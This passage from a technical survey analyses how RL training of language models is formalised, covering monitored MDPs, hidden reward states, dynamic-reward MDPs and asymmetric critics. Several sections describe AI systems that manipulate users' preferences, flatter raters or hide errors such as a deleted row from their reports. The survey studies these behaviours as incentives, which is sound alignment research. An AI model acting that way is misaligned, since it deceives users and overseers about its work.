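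An agent can also be more or less cautious. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the same visible data, drew ten at a time and improved the policy against the worst of the ten. The monitored half now had both ordinary plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also had unfamiliar types of plant. With a single reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about 4.0 times per episode, nearly as often as the ordinary plants beside it (4.1). The cautious policy watered this type 81% less and the ordinary plants 16% more. The 81% figure is imprecise because the confidence interval for the 4.0 runs from 0.8 to 8.0.

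### Conversations that nobody rates

These papers test monitored MDPs on small simulated tasks, and literature searches found no application to language models. But the model fits unrated conversations well. The environment state is the conversation, and the environment reward is how well it served the user. The monitor state records whether the user is still there and willing to rate. Asking for feedback is a monitor action, with a small negative monitor reward for the interruption. The symbol $\bot$ stands for a session that ends without a rating.

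How a model treats a missing rating, $\bot$, can determine which assistant looks better. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1. One assistant resolves 80% of requests and doesn't ask for a rating, so 10% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied ones leave one. Another resolves 70% and always asks, and 40% of all its users leave a rating.

| Average reward per conversation | Quiet assistant | Assistant that asks |
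|---|---|---|
| If every user gave a rating | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Unrated conversations counted as zero | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Unrated conversations skipped | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| Predicted by a reward model that can tell from the transcript whether the request was resolved | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Both simple treatments rank the worse assistant higher. The reward model ranks the assistants correctly only because the transcript shows whether the assistant succeeded. If the transcript looks the same either way, as when the assistant deletes a row without mentioning it, the reward model can only average the ratings it gets. For the quiet assistant, that average is −0.11, because unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating.

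If nobody rates responses to a certain kind of request, assuming the worst gives every response a reward of −1. Under the KL-penalised objective, equal rewards leave the reference policy unchanged, which is a sensible default. But if raters have scored a single response to a prompt, with an average of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$, the closed-form optimum multiplies that response's odds against each unrated response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A developer who assumes the worst therefore needs a larger KL penalty, or a reward model that gives some credit to responses similar to the rated one.

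Users who leave no rating often still write something useful, such as "No, the March one." *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) describes an agent that learns only from such messages. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives text that depends on it, but never sees the action's reward, which is between 0 and 1. The paper assumes the agent can interpret the text as evidence about the reward, since it could not learn otherwise.

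### Ratings that depend on an inner state

When an evaluator does give a rating, it may depend on their mood. A correct update might get a thumbs-up 90% of the time from a calm user and 60% from a user still irritated by a wrong guess two turns earlier. If the two kinds of user are equally common, a reward model that is given only the last exchange predicts 75% for both. It therefore attributes part of the irritation's effect to the update and none to the guess that caused it.

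*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models this with a hidden internal state $u_h$ at each step $h$, such as an emotion or the reader's confidence that a text is making sense.

- The agent sees the states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current ones, $P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)$.
- The internal state is drawn from a distribution that can depend on everything so far, including earlier internal states.
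- The reward $r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)$ depends on the internal state. It arrives at $p$ chosen steps, which may include steps before the end.
- The agent sees neither the internal state nor the reward. It sees feedback, such as a thumbs-up whose probability rises with the reward.

When the feedback is a comparison, two runs proceed in parallel, and the feedback at each chosen step depends on the difference between their rewards. If only the last step has a reward and there is a single internal state, this is ordinary preference training.

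The model differs from a POMDP in how the hidden part changes. In a POMDP, the current state and action are enough to predict the next hidden state, whereas an internal state here can depend on the whole past. Including the past in the hidden state would make the model a POMDP, but the number of hidden states could then grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Another difference is that the internal state affects the rewards but not the transitions. An irritated user can give a lower rating, but her irritation doesn't affect her next message beyond what the visible state already predicts.

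Kausik and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total amount by which the policies used during learning fall short of the best one. If the best policy earns 0.9 per conversation and the current one earns 0.7, that conversation adds 0.2. For their theorems, they assume that the visible history determines the internal state, so the reward is an unknown function of the history. Their algorithm POR-UCRL keeps every model of the world that fits the data and follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. After $T$ episodes, its regret is at most about

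$$\Big(p\,S\sqrt{HA} + \sum_{h} \sqrt{d_{E,h}\, d_{C,h}}\Big)\sqrt{T},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the episode length, and the two $d$ terms measure how complicated the reward at each feedback step could be. Because the bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall per episode shrinks, by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in episodes.

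The first term accounts for learning the transitions. Kausik and colleagues compare it with the alternative of treating each history as a separate state, which requires learning the transitions for every history. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, there are up to $50^{10}$ histories, or about $10^{17}$. The advantage over this alternative is smaller in the single-episode model, where each text is already its own state and developers know the transitions. The main difficulty there is learning the reward, which the second term covers.

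Feedback during the interaction can greatly reduce that second cost. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit if all the earlier digits are also right. A four-digit lock with ten options per digit takes at most 40 tries if every click is audible, and up to 10,000 if the only signal is whether the lock opens. They also allow for clicks that are sometimes too faint to hear. They prove that any algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{A^H T}$ when feedback comes only at the end. When feedback comes at every step, an existing algorithm called GOLF avoids this exponential dependence on $H$ because it learns the value of all the steps together. POR-UCRL's guarantee stays exponential even with clicks, because the algorithm learns the reward at each step separately.

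This is a good argument for collecting feedback partway through a proof or a long task, as long as a person can judge each step. It assumes a combination-lock problem, in which the steps build on one another, and the work is largely theoretical.

An algorithm built for ratings can also fail on comparisons. If it treats a pair of policies as one action and the comparison as its score, it will learn to pair the best policy with the worst, since that gives the most lopsided result. With policies worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, it would compare the first with the third, and users would get 0.5 on average. Kausik and colleagues fix this by considering only policies that could still be the best, given the data, and choosing the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

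The objective scores each step by the person's internal state at that step. If the language model's actions can change that state, a policy can earn more by putting people in a state where they rate more generously. The formal model doesn't distinguish this from doing better work.

### Rewards that the model can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) introduces the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), which adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states to an ordinary MDP. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and the model's actions can affect the next cognitive state through the transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$. The latent goal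 of a dialogue POMDP, by contrast, is unknown but fixed.

Making $\theta$ part of the state would let a program predict how the person will change, but it would not determine which version of the person should judge the result, and two versions can disagree about the same action. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reachable reward function.

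In their main example, a recommender system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob values this at −100 in his natural state. Once he has seen it, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who values it at 100. If the system does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to either version of Bob. Over three steps, starting from the natural Bob, eight notions of alignment score the two simplest policies as follows:

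| Notion | Who judges each step | Never show it | Always show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | 0 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 0 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been at that step without the system | 0 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is, but the system may not change how he develops | 0 | Not allowed |
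| Myopic reward | Bob as he is, with the system looking only one step ahead | 0 | −100 at the first step |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob, chosen by the designer | 0 | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, each of whom can veto | 0 | Not allowed |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows only policies that every version of the person likes at least as much as having no system. Among those, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off.

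The rewards alone don't justify siding with the natural Bob, as most readers will. The same rewards could describe a reluctant person who was encouraged to take up running and is glad of it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not determine which notion is right.

### How the eight notions fail

Under both real-time and final reward, influencing Bob can increase the system's total reward. Under real-time reward, the system loses 100 once, when the natural Bob judges it, and the influenced Bob's approval makes up for that loss from the third step on. Under final reward, the system avoids the loss because the natural Bob never judges it, so manipulating him is the best policy even if there is only one step.

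Myopic reward prevents only influence that takes time to increase reward. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases users at once but erodes their trust in later recommendations, so a system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. Myopic systems are also less capable.

The initial, natural shifts and privileged rewards each rely on a judge that the system can't change. This removes the incentive to influence the judge, but the judge may be a poor one. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the initial reward favors keeping him that way, even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on his new preferences may not help, because by then he may want more conspiracy theories.

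A fixed judge can also favour influence that makes the person worse off by their own later standards. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one, with a reward of −10 per step. An assistant that optimises Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Natural shifts reward favours the same behaviour, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition.

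Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these outcomes, but often by selecting a policy of doing nothing, which is the only policy either one allows in Bob's case. A tutor or a therapist is supposed to change people, but constrained real-time reward forbids any change, and ParetoUD permits only changes that every version of the person accepts.

These verdicts depend on knowing what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how the person would have developed under a policy that does nothing. It's unclear what doing nothing means for an assistant that someone chose to open, since the person might have asked a friend or another assistant instead. Their analysis also assumes the designer knows every cognitive state and how people move between them. They argue this strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even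 with perfect knowledge.

Changing the horizon length doesn't solve the problem in general either. A longer horizon gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from it, but it also counts any later loss of reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that under real-time reward, influence becomes optimal at some horizon if it leads to a higher long-run average reward than the best policy without it. Their theorem covers people with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. For example, if changing a user loses 50 points of satisfaction but the user then rates every later turn 1 point higher, the change raises total reward once more than 50 later turns have passed.

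### Which notion does current training follow?

Carroll and colleagues also match common training methods to the eight notions.

- Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, so they follow real-time reward.
- Standard RLHF, as Ouyang and colleagues practised it, resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. It also resembles myopic reward, since the horizon is one response.
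- Learning a user's preferences once and then training over long conversations resembles initial reward. A therapy chatbot trained this way could keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the user endorsed at the start.

The second match suggests that training favours any response that wins over the rater, including by flattery or a confident tone. The matches are arguments by analogy, and Carroll and colleagues say they depend on simplifications. In RLHF, the person whose mind changes during training is usually a contractor who reads one response, while the user's mind changes over many conversations. A policy trained on the contractor's approval can still influence the user, but the training signal doesn't include those later effects.

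### Effects beyond one conversation

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position* (August 2026), a paper on language models and well-being, that those later effects now matter a great deal because people ask assistants about relationships and hard decisions. Raters compare single responses, so training rewards whatever pleases at the next turn. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeating it over weeks can delay an honest assessment, and ratings of single turns don't penalise that delay.

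As evidence, the paper cites studies in which models endorsed users' questionable framings much more often than people did. Other cited studies found that users readily followed personal advice from AI without any gain in well-being, and that flattering models made users more dependent and less inclined to act for others' benefit. The paper also mentions that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering. These findings fit the analysis by Carroll and colleagues, but they concern finished models, whose training mixed many signals, so they don't isolate user approval as the cause. The paper's accounts of users who became delusional come from news reports, which can't show how common such cases are.

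Anderson and colleagues propose keeping the default assistant and adding an opt-in mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being. They describe three kinds of training signal, in order of cost.

1. Score single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that these scores predict the outcomes that matter.
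2. Train a model to predict the eventual outcome from a partial conversation, and use its predictions as earlier rewards. Potential-based shaping is one way to do this, but someone still has to define a good outcome.
3. Compare whole histories by their results, preferring those that end in less regret or more clarity. This needs outcome labels collected over time.

The outcome labels would come from voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later. In a monitored MDP, a follow-up is a monitor action that reveals the reward for users who answer and returns $\bot$ for the rest, who may differ from them. Anderson and colleagues accept that such measurements are noisy and raise privacy concerns, but reply that developers already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits.

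Regret is also a judgement by the later self, so training on it resembles training on final reward over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained on her future satisfaction might instead learn to soothe her worries about her health. Alice would then report no regret at the follow-up, and the assistant's behaviour would count as a success.

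Anderson and colleagues try to limit such steering by letting users choose the assistant's role, such as a coach who challenges them, and by requiring the assistant to explain its pushback in terms of the user's stated goals. Users can also overrule it at any time. This protects Alice from a paternalistic assistant, but it also means that when she wants fast food, she can override her earlier request that the assistant not listen to her.

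## When does a POMDP say more than an MDP over full histories?

A multi-turn MDP and a dialogue POMDP can describe the same conversation, but only the POMDP includes the user's goal in its state. They have the same best policy if the MDP's state is the full history of everything the model has observed and done.

### Turning a POMDP into an MDP

Take a POMDP with hidden states $s$, transitions $p(s' \mid s,a)$, observation probabilities $O(o \mid s')$ and reward $r(s,a)$. Let $h$ be the history and $b(s \mid h)$ the belief it leads to. The history MDP keeps the actions and the discount factor, and uses $h$ as its state. Its reward is the expected reward given the history:

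$$\bar r(h,a) = \sum_s b(s \mid h)\, r(s,a).$$

Each step appends the action and the next observation to the history, with probability

$$P(o \mid h,a) = \sum_s b(s \mid h) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, O(o \mid s').$$

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, call the result the equivalent history-MDP. The equivalence has a short proof:

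1. The policy chooses actions from the history alone, so its probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule. Every policy that reaches $h$ therefore has the same belief there. The new reward and transition depend only on $h$ and $a$, as an MDP requires.
2. Under any policy, each history has the same probability in both problems. Both start with the same distribution over first observations, and each step multiplies the probability by $\pi(a \mid h)\,P(o \mid h,a)$.
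3. In the POMDP, the average of $r(s,a)$ over the hidden states that fit $h$ is $\bar r(h,a)$. The expected reward at each step is therefore the same in both problems.
4. Every policy has the same expected return in both problems, so the best policies and the optimal value also agree.

The KL penalty doesn't disturb this, because at each history it depends only on the trained policy and the reference policy.

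In the workshop example, 60% of users mean April and asking a question has a reward of −0.1. In the history MDP, an immediate April update has a reward of 0.6. Asking leads to a history ending in "April" with probability 0.6 or "March" with probability 0.4. The correct update then has a reward of 1 in either case, so asking is worth 0.9, as in the POMDP.

A language model that reads its whole transcript, including the prompt, its own messages and all the environment tokens, already has the history as its input, so it doesn't have to compute a belief. If a simulator draws a hidden goal for each conversation, an immediate April update scores 1 or 0 depending on that goal, and the scores average 0.6. Policy-gradient training needs only that average to be right.

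Having the right input doesn't mean that the model uses it well, as the losses that Laban and colleagues measured show.

### One problem, two labels

Because the two descriptions are equivalent, researchers use both. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, model ordinary single-response training as a POMDP in which each action is a token and the observation is the sequence of tokens so far. They don't name anything in the state that the tokens leave out, and they add that the procedure amounts to contextual bandits. Lambert and Calandra (2023) repeat the definition almost word for word in *The Alignment Ceiling*.

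The hidden part of the state could be what the writer of the prompt wanted. The reward $r(x,y)$ would then be an average over everyone who might write that prompt, and training would be exactly the same as in the MDP.

Papers on dialogue are also split between the two models. Wang and colleagues, who use ITPO for tutoring and medical consultations, model the problem as a POMDP whose state includes the user's goal. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models for negotiations and other social conversations in which the other party has a private goal, but they call the problem an MDP. In both cases, the policy and PPO's value network take the conversation as input. The two methods assign rewards to turns differently, but neither choice depends on whether the problem is called an MDP or a POMDP.

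Wang and Jiang (2026), in *PRIME*, also define an MDP, then list the user's latent intent among the difficulties. Their system stores written lessons from past conversations and retrieves them in similar situations, without ever changing the model's weights. It therefore uses little of the formalism except the rewards.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models text adventures as a POMDP, where a message such as "You are in front of a garden" describes only part of the world. The agent's policy conditions on the whole history, so it is a policy for the MDP over full histories.

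Sometimes the algorithm does use the hidden state. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, train a model for sales calls to restaurants and couriers, using a better-informed copy of the policy as the teacher. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, give hidden information to the critic. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes PUMA, a system that keeps an explicit belief about the user's state and uses it to choose each reply.

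The table sorts these systems by whether they use the hidden part for anything beyond simulating the user and computing the reward.

| System | Label | Hidden part | Further use of the hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-response training | POMDP | Not named | None |
| ITPO | POMDP | User's goal | None |
| IntentRL (questions before research) | POMDP | User's requirements | None |
| SocialRL | MDP | Other party's goal | None |
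| PRIME | MDP | User's intent | None |
| Sales calls | MDP | User's concerns | A copy of the policy reads it and teaches the other |
| SWEET-RL | POMDP | Reference solution | The critic reads it |
| PUMA | POMDP | User's state | The system estimates it at every turn |

Whether a paper calls its model an MDP or a POMDP doesn't reliably indicate whether its algorithm uses a hidden state. The sales system is called an MDP but uses the hidden state heavily, while three of the POMDPs would work exactly the same as MDPs over full histories.

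### Priors and the value of a question

A POMDP makes the prior over hidden states explicit. In the workshop example, the reward of 0.6 for an April update and the probability of 0.4 for the reply "March" are separate numbers in the history MDP, but in the POMDP both follow from the assumption that 60% of users mean April. If that share rises to 90%, the reward becomes 0.9, the probability of "March" falls to 0.1, and asking a question is no longer worth more than guessing. A developer who knows only the history MDP would have to estimate both numbers again from new conversations.

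The POMDP also separates the information a question reveals from the question's other effects. The history MDP gives the question the same total value, but it does not identify the 0.4 gained by avoiding wrong guesses as the value of information.

Systems that track a belief can use this directly. PUMA chooses replies by a single criterion that combines learning about the user with achieving the conversation's goal. Its developers report better outcomes in long dialogues. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) uses a POMDP with four possible visitor intentions on a website and four actions, small enough to compute the exact belief at every turn.

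The best policy in a POMDP already values information by how much it improves later decisions, so a separate reward for information can lead to worse choices. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the user means April. Answering is worth 0.95 and asking is worth 0.9, so it should answer. A bonus equal to the uncertainty that the reply removes, measured as entropy, would add about 0.2 to the value of asking and make the model ask.

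### Critics that read what the policy cannot

During training in a simulator, the hidden state is available, but the deployed model will never have it. The policy therefore has to work without the hidden state, while the critic can use any information from the simulator because developers discard the critic after training. Researchers call this an asymmetric actor-critic method.

Baisero and Amato show that a common version, in which the critic takes the hidden state as input instead of the history, is unsound. The state doesn't determine what the policy will do next, because it doesn't include what the policy has observed so far. They prove that a value based only on the state is generally ill-defined, and that even when it is well defined, it generally biases training.

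In the workshop example, suppose the assistant currently updates the schedule the user named, or the April schedule if it has no further information. The credit for a question is its reward of −0.1, plus the critic's value after the reply, minus the critic's value before the question.

| The critic reads | Credit if the user means April | Credit if the user means March | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
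| The history | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The user's goal | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Both | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Asking is worth 0.9 and guessing 0.6, so the correct credit for asking is 0.3. A critic that takes only the goal as input gives the same value before and after the user's reply, so its estimate includes the penalty for asking but not the benefit. Training with it would lead the assistant never to ask. A critic given both the goal and the conversation assigns different credit for the two kinds of user, but the policy's input is the same for both when it chooses whether to ask, so the credit averages to 0.3 over the updates.

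Giving the critic the goal as well as the history doesn't change the average, but it can make the values easier to learn because the critic no longer has to infer what the user wants from the text. When the assistant guesses, this critic's value already accounts for the outcome, so the guess gets no credit or blame. A critic that reads only the history assigns the guess +0.4 if it happens to be right and −0.6 if it happens to be wrong.

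SWEET-RL uses this kind of sound critic. Zhou and colleagues split the state into the interaction so far, which the policy reads, and a fixed hidden part, such as a reference solution. In their main task, the model is given only a general description of a Python function to write. It can question a simulated user, who reads the reference code, for up to ten rounds, and succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests.

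1. They collected 15,000 conversations and paired better with worse ones for the same task.
2. They trained a language model as the critic. A message's score is the average, over its tokens, of the log ratio between the critic's probability and that of a frozen copy, with the reference solution in the context. Training makes the scores add up to a higher total in the better conversation, under the Bradley–Terry model.
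3. At each turn, they sampled 16 possible messages from the policy and ranked them with the critic. They then drew one from the top half and one from the bottom half, and trained the policy on the pair with direct preference optimisation.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 test tasks, in per cent, are:

| Training | Tests passed | Functions that pass every test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 22.4 |
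| Imitating successful conversations | 40.9 | 28.2 |
| Preference optimisation on whole conversations | 48.0 | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL | 56.8 | 40.4 |

Taking the reference solution away from the critic lowered the method's score by nine points, to below that of a simpler method without a critic. With 1,000 tasks, random variation in which tasks were chosen accounts for only a point or two, although differences between training runs could add more. This is the clearest evidence that the hidden state can improve training when an algorithm uses it.

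Some of the gain probably comes from reducing the effect of luck in the user's replies. Fitting turn scores to the outcome works well only if the scores add up to the outcome, and an unexpected reply can prevent that. A critic given the reference code can usually predict the replies.

The ranking in step 3 discards part of what the critic learns. In the workshop example, a critic that knows the goal would rank the guess above the question for most users, so training on its rankings would favour guessing, as a rater's comparisons of single replies do. Programming tasks mostly avoid this problem because a function has many unstated details, and a guess seldom gets them all right.

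Learning from a better-informed teacher has a more serious version of the same weakness. In the sales system, the teacher is the same policy as the student, but with the user's hidden concerns added to its context. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. If nothing else guides training, the student learns the average of what the teacher would do for each possible user. In the workshop example, the teacher knows the month, so it never asks. The student would learn to update the April schedule 60% of the time and the March schedule 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.52, which is worse than always guessing April.

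Zhang and colleagues recognise that the student can't fully imitate the teacher, and they add reinforcement learning on the outcome of the call and on changes in the simulated user's willingness to accept. Imitation may also do less harm in sales than in the workshop example, because raising a likely concern invites the user to talk about it. In their pilot study, showing models the hidden concerns raised acceptance far more than either GRPO or giving each model 16 attempts.

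### When the model reads only part of the history

The history MDP uses the full history as its state. Once a system drops or summarises old text, two histories that call for different actions can be reduced to the same text, which then no longer works as a state. The POMDP label on long-running agents has consequences in such cases, including the context folding that Su and colleagues study. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) also gives the bounded window as a reason for partial observability, but its policy formula still conditions on the full history.

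POMDP theory gives a test for summaries of the history. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing well, so a summary loses nothing important if it leads to the same belief. For example, "The user means the March workshop" passes this test, but "The user clarified which workshop she meant" fails because it omits which workshop she meant.

The theory also shows how to train a policy that acts on a summary. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, study a policy with a compressed memory of its history. A critic that reads only this memory can be wrong, because two histories with the same memory may come from different hidden states. They prove that a critic that reads the memory and the true state is correct:

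1. The policy's action depends on the history only through the memory.
2. The next state depends on the current state and the action, and the next observation depends on the next state.
3. The next memory depends on the old memory, the action and the new observation.
4. The state and the memory together therefore determine the distribution of everything that follows, and the rest of the history adds nothing.

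The proof assumes the memory update is deterministic, but the argument also covers a summary that a language model samples at random, as long as the new summary depends only on the old summary, the last action and the latest observation.

In their experiment, a simulated drone with a camera chases another drone, which may disappear behind a wall. Over 20 training runs for each critic, the new critic did at least as well as one that builds its own memory of the history, and it learned faster. It slightly outperformed a critic that reads only the true state, but only in the arena with the wall. The bias that Baisero and Amato describe was therefore mild in this task, where the drone doesn't have to ask anyone for information. None of these papers includes a comparable test of language models that write their own summaries.

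### Where a larger state does not help

Taking the history as the state makes up for the policy's lack of information, but it doesn't correct a reward based on what the evaluator believes happened. The software-installing agent that Lang and colleagues analyse sees every state, so its problem is already an MDP. It still learns to hide errors because its ratings depend on the evaluator's beliefs. Such ratings don't supply the reward $\bar r(h,a)$, which averages the true reward over hidden states.

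Unobserved and changing rewards cause related difficulties. In a monitored MDP, every history has an expected reward, but the learner may not observe it. If the user's preferences change during the interaction, $r(s,a)$ isn't defined until someone decides which version of those preferences it should reflect.

The equivalence also covers only one episode. Suppose the same user makes 20 requests over a year and always means the March workshop. An assistant with no memory of earlier conversations has to ask every time and earns 20 × 0.9 = 18.0. One that keeps a note from the first conversation earns 0.9 + 19 = 19.9. Training that draws a new user for every conversation does not reward keeping the note.

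Developers could restore the equivalence by treating all of a user's conversations as one episode. They would then need a simulator of how people behave over months, and the model would have to read the entire record or a summary that passes the test above.

### How hard is it to find the best policy?

Rewriting a POMDP as an MDP doesn't make it easier to solve. Known algorithms solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, but *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. An efficient general algorithm is therefore even less likely to exist for it than for NP-complete problems.

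This is consistent with the equivalence because the history MDP is much larger than the POMDP it comes from. With three possible actions and three possible observations per turn, there are $9^{10}$ histories of ten turns, or about 3.5 billion, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the history MDP is still far too slow.

A trained network has a fixed size, so it can't store a separate choice for every history. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers policies with this kind of limit, over a fixed number of steps. Finding the best one is still complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe to be well beyond polynomial time. Even computing the exact expected reward of one small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE.

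The second result matters less in practice because developers can estimate a policy's average reward by running it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average over 10,000 simulated conversations has a standard error of at most 0.005. The first result limits learned policies more. Developers can train a policy and measure how much it improves, but no general method can efficiently show how far it remains from the best one.

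These results concern the worst case, and particular problems can be much easier. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, report a high level of play in a partially observed version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states. Their planner samples possible futures without computing an exact belief. They claim good performance but not optimality, and the same limit applies to claims about language models trained on sampled conversations.

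### One request under each formalisation

The table shows how each model treats the request "Update the workshop schedule with the new room". The predictions assume that training reaches its optimum, that 60% of such users mean April, that asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, and that replies are clear.

| Formalisation | State | Who sees it | Where the reward comes from | Predicted behaviour |
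|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-episode model | The prompt and the tokens so far | The model sees all of it | A rater or reward model scores one reply | Updates the April schedule at once |
| Multi-turn MDP | The conversation so far | The model sees all of it | A score for the finished conversation | Asks which workshop, because those conversations average 0.9 |
| POMDP with tools | The conversation and the user's files | The model sees the conversation and the files it opens | A check of the final files | Searches the files first if that costs less than a question |
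| Dialogue POMDP | The conversation and the user's goal | Only the user sees the goal | A score that depends on the goal | Asks if the likelier workshop has a probability below 0.9 |
| Assistance game | The files and the user's goal | The user sees both, and the model infers the goal | The user and the model share one reward | Asks, and the user learns to name the month |
| Partly informed evaluator | Everything the model did | The model sees all of it, and the evaluator sees a report | The evaluator's belief about what happened | Leaves the deleted row out of the report |
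| Monitored MDP | The conversation and whether the user will rate it | The model sees both, but sees the reward only if the user rates | The quality of the work, rated or not | Requests ratings while learning, then stops |
| Hidden reward states | The conversation and the user's mood | The model sees only the conversation | Feedback that depends on the mood | Asks early, because a wrong guess lowers later ratings |
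| Dynamic-reward MDP | The conversation and the user's current preferences | The model sees both, by assumption | Whichever version of the user the designer chooses | If the final version judges, may persuade the user that nine o'clock is fine |
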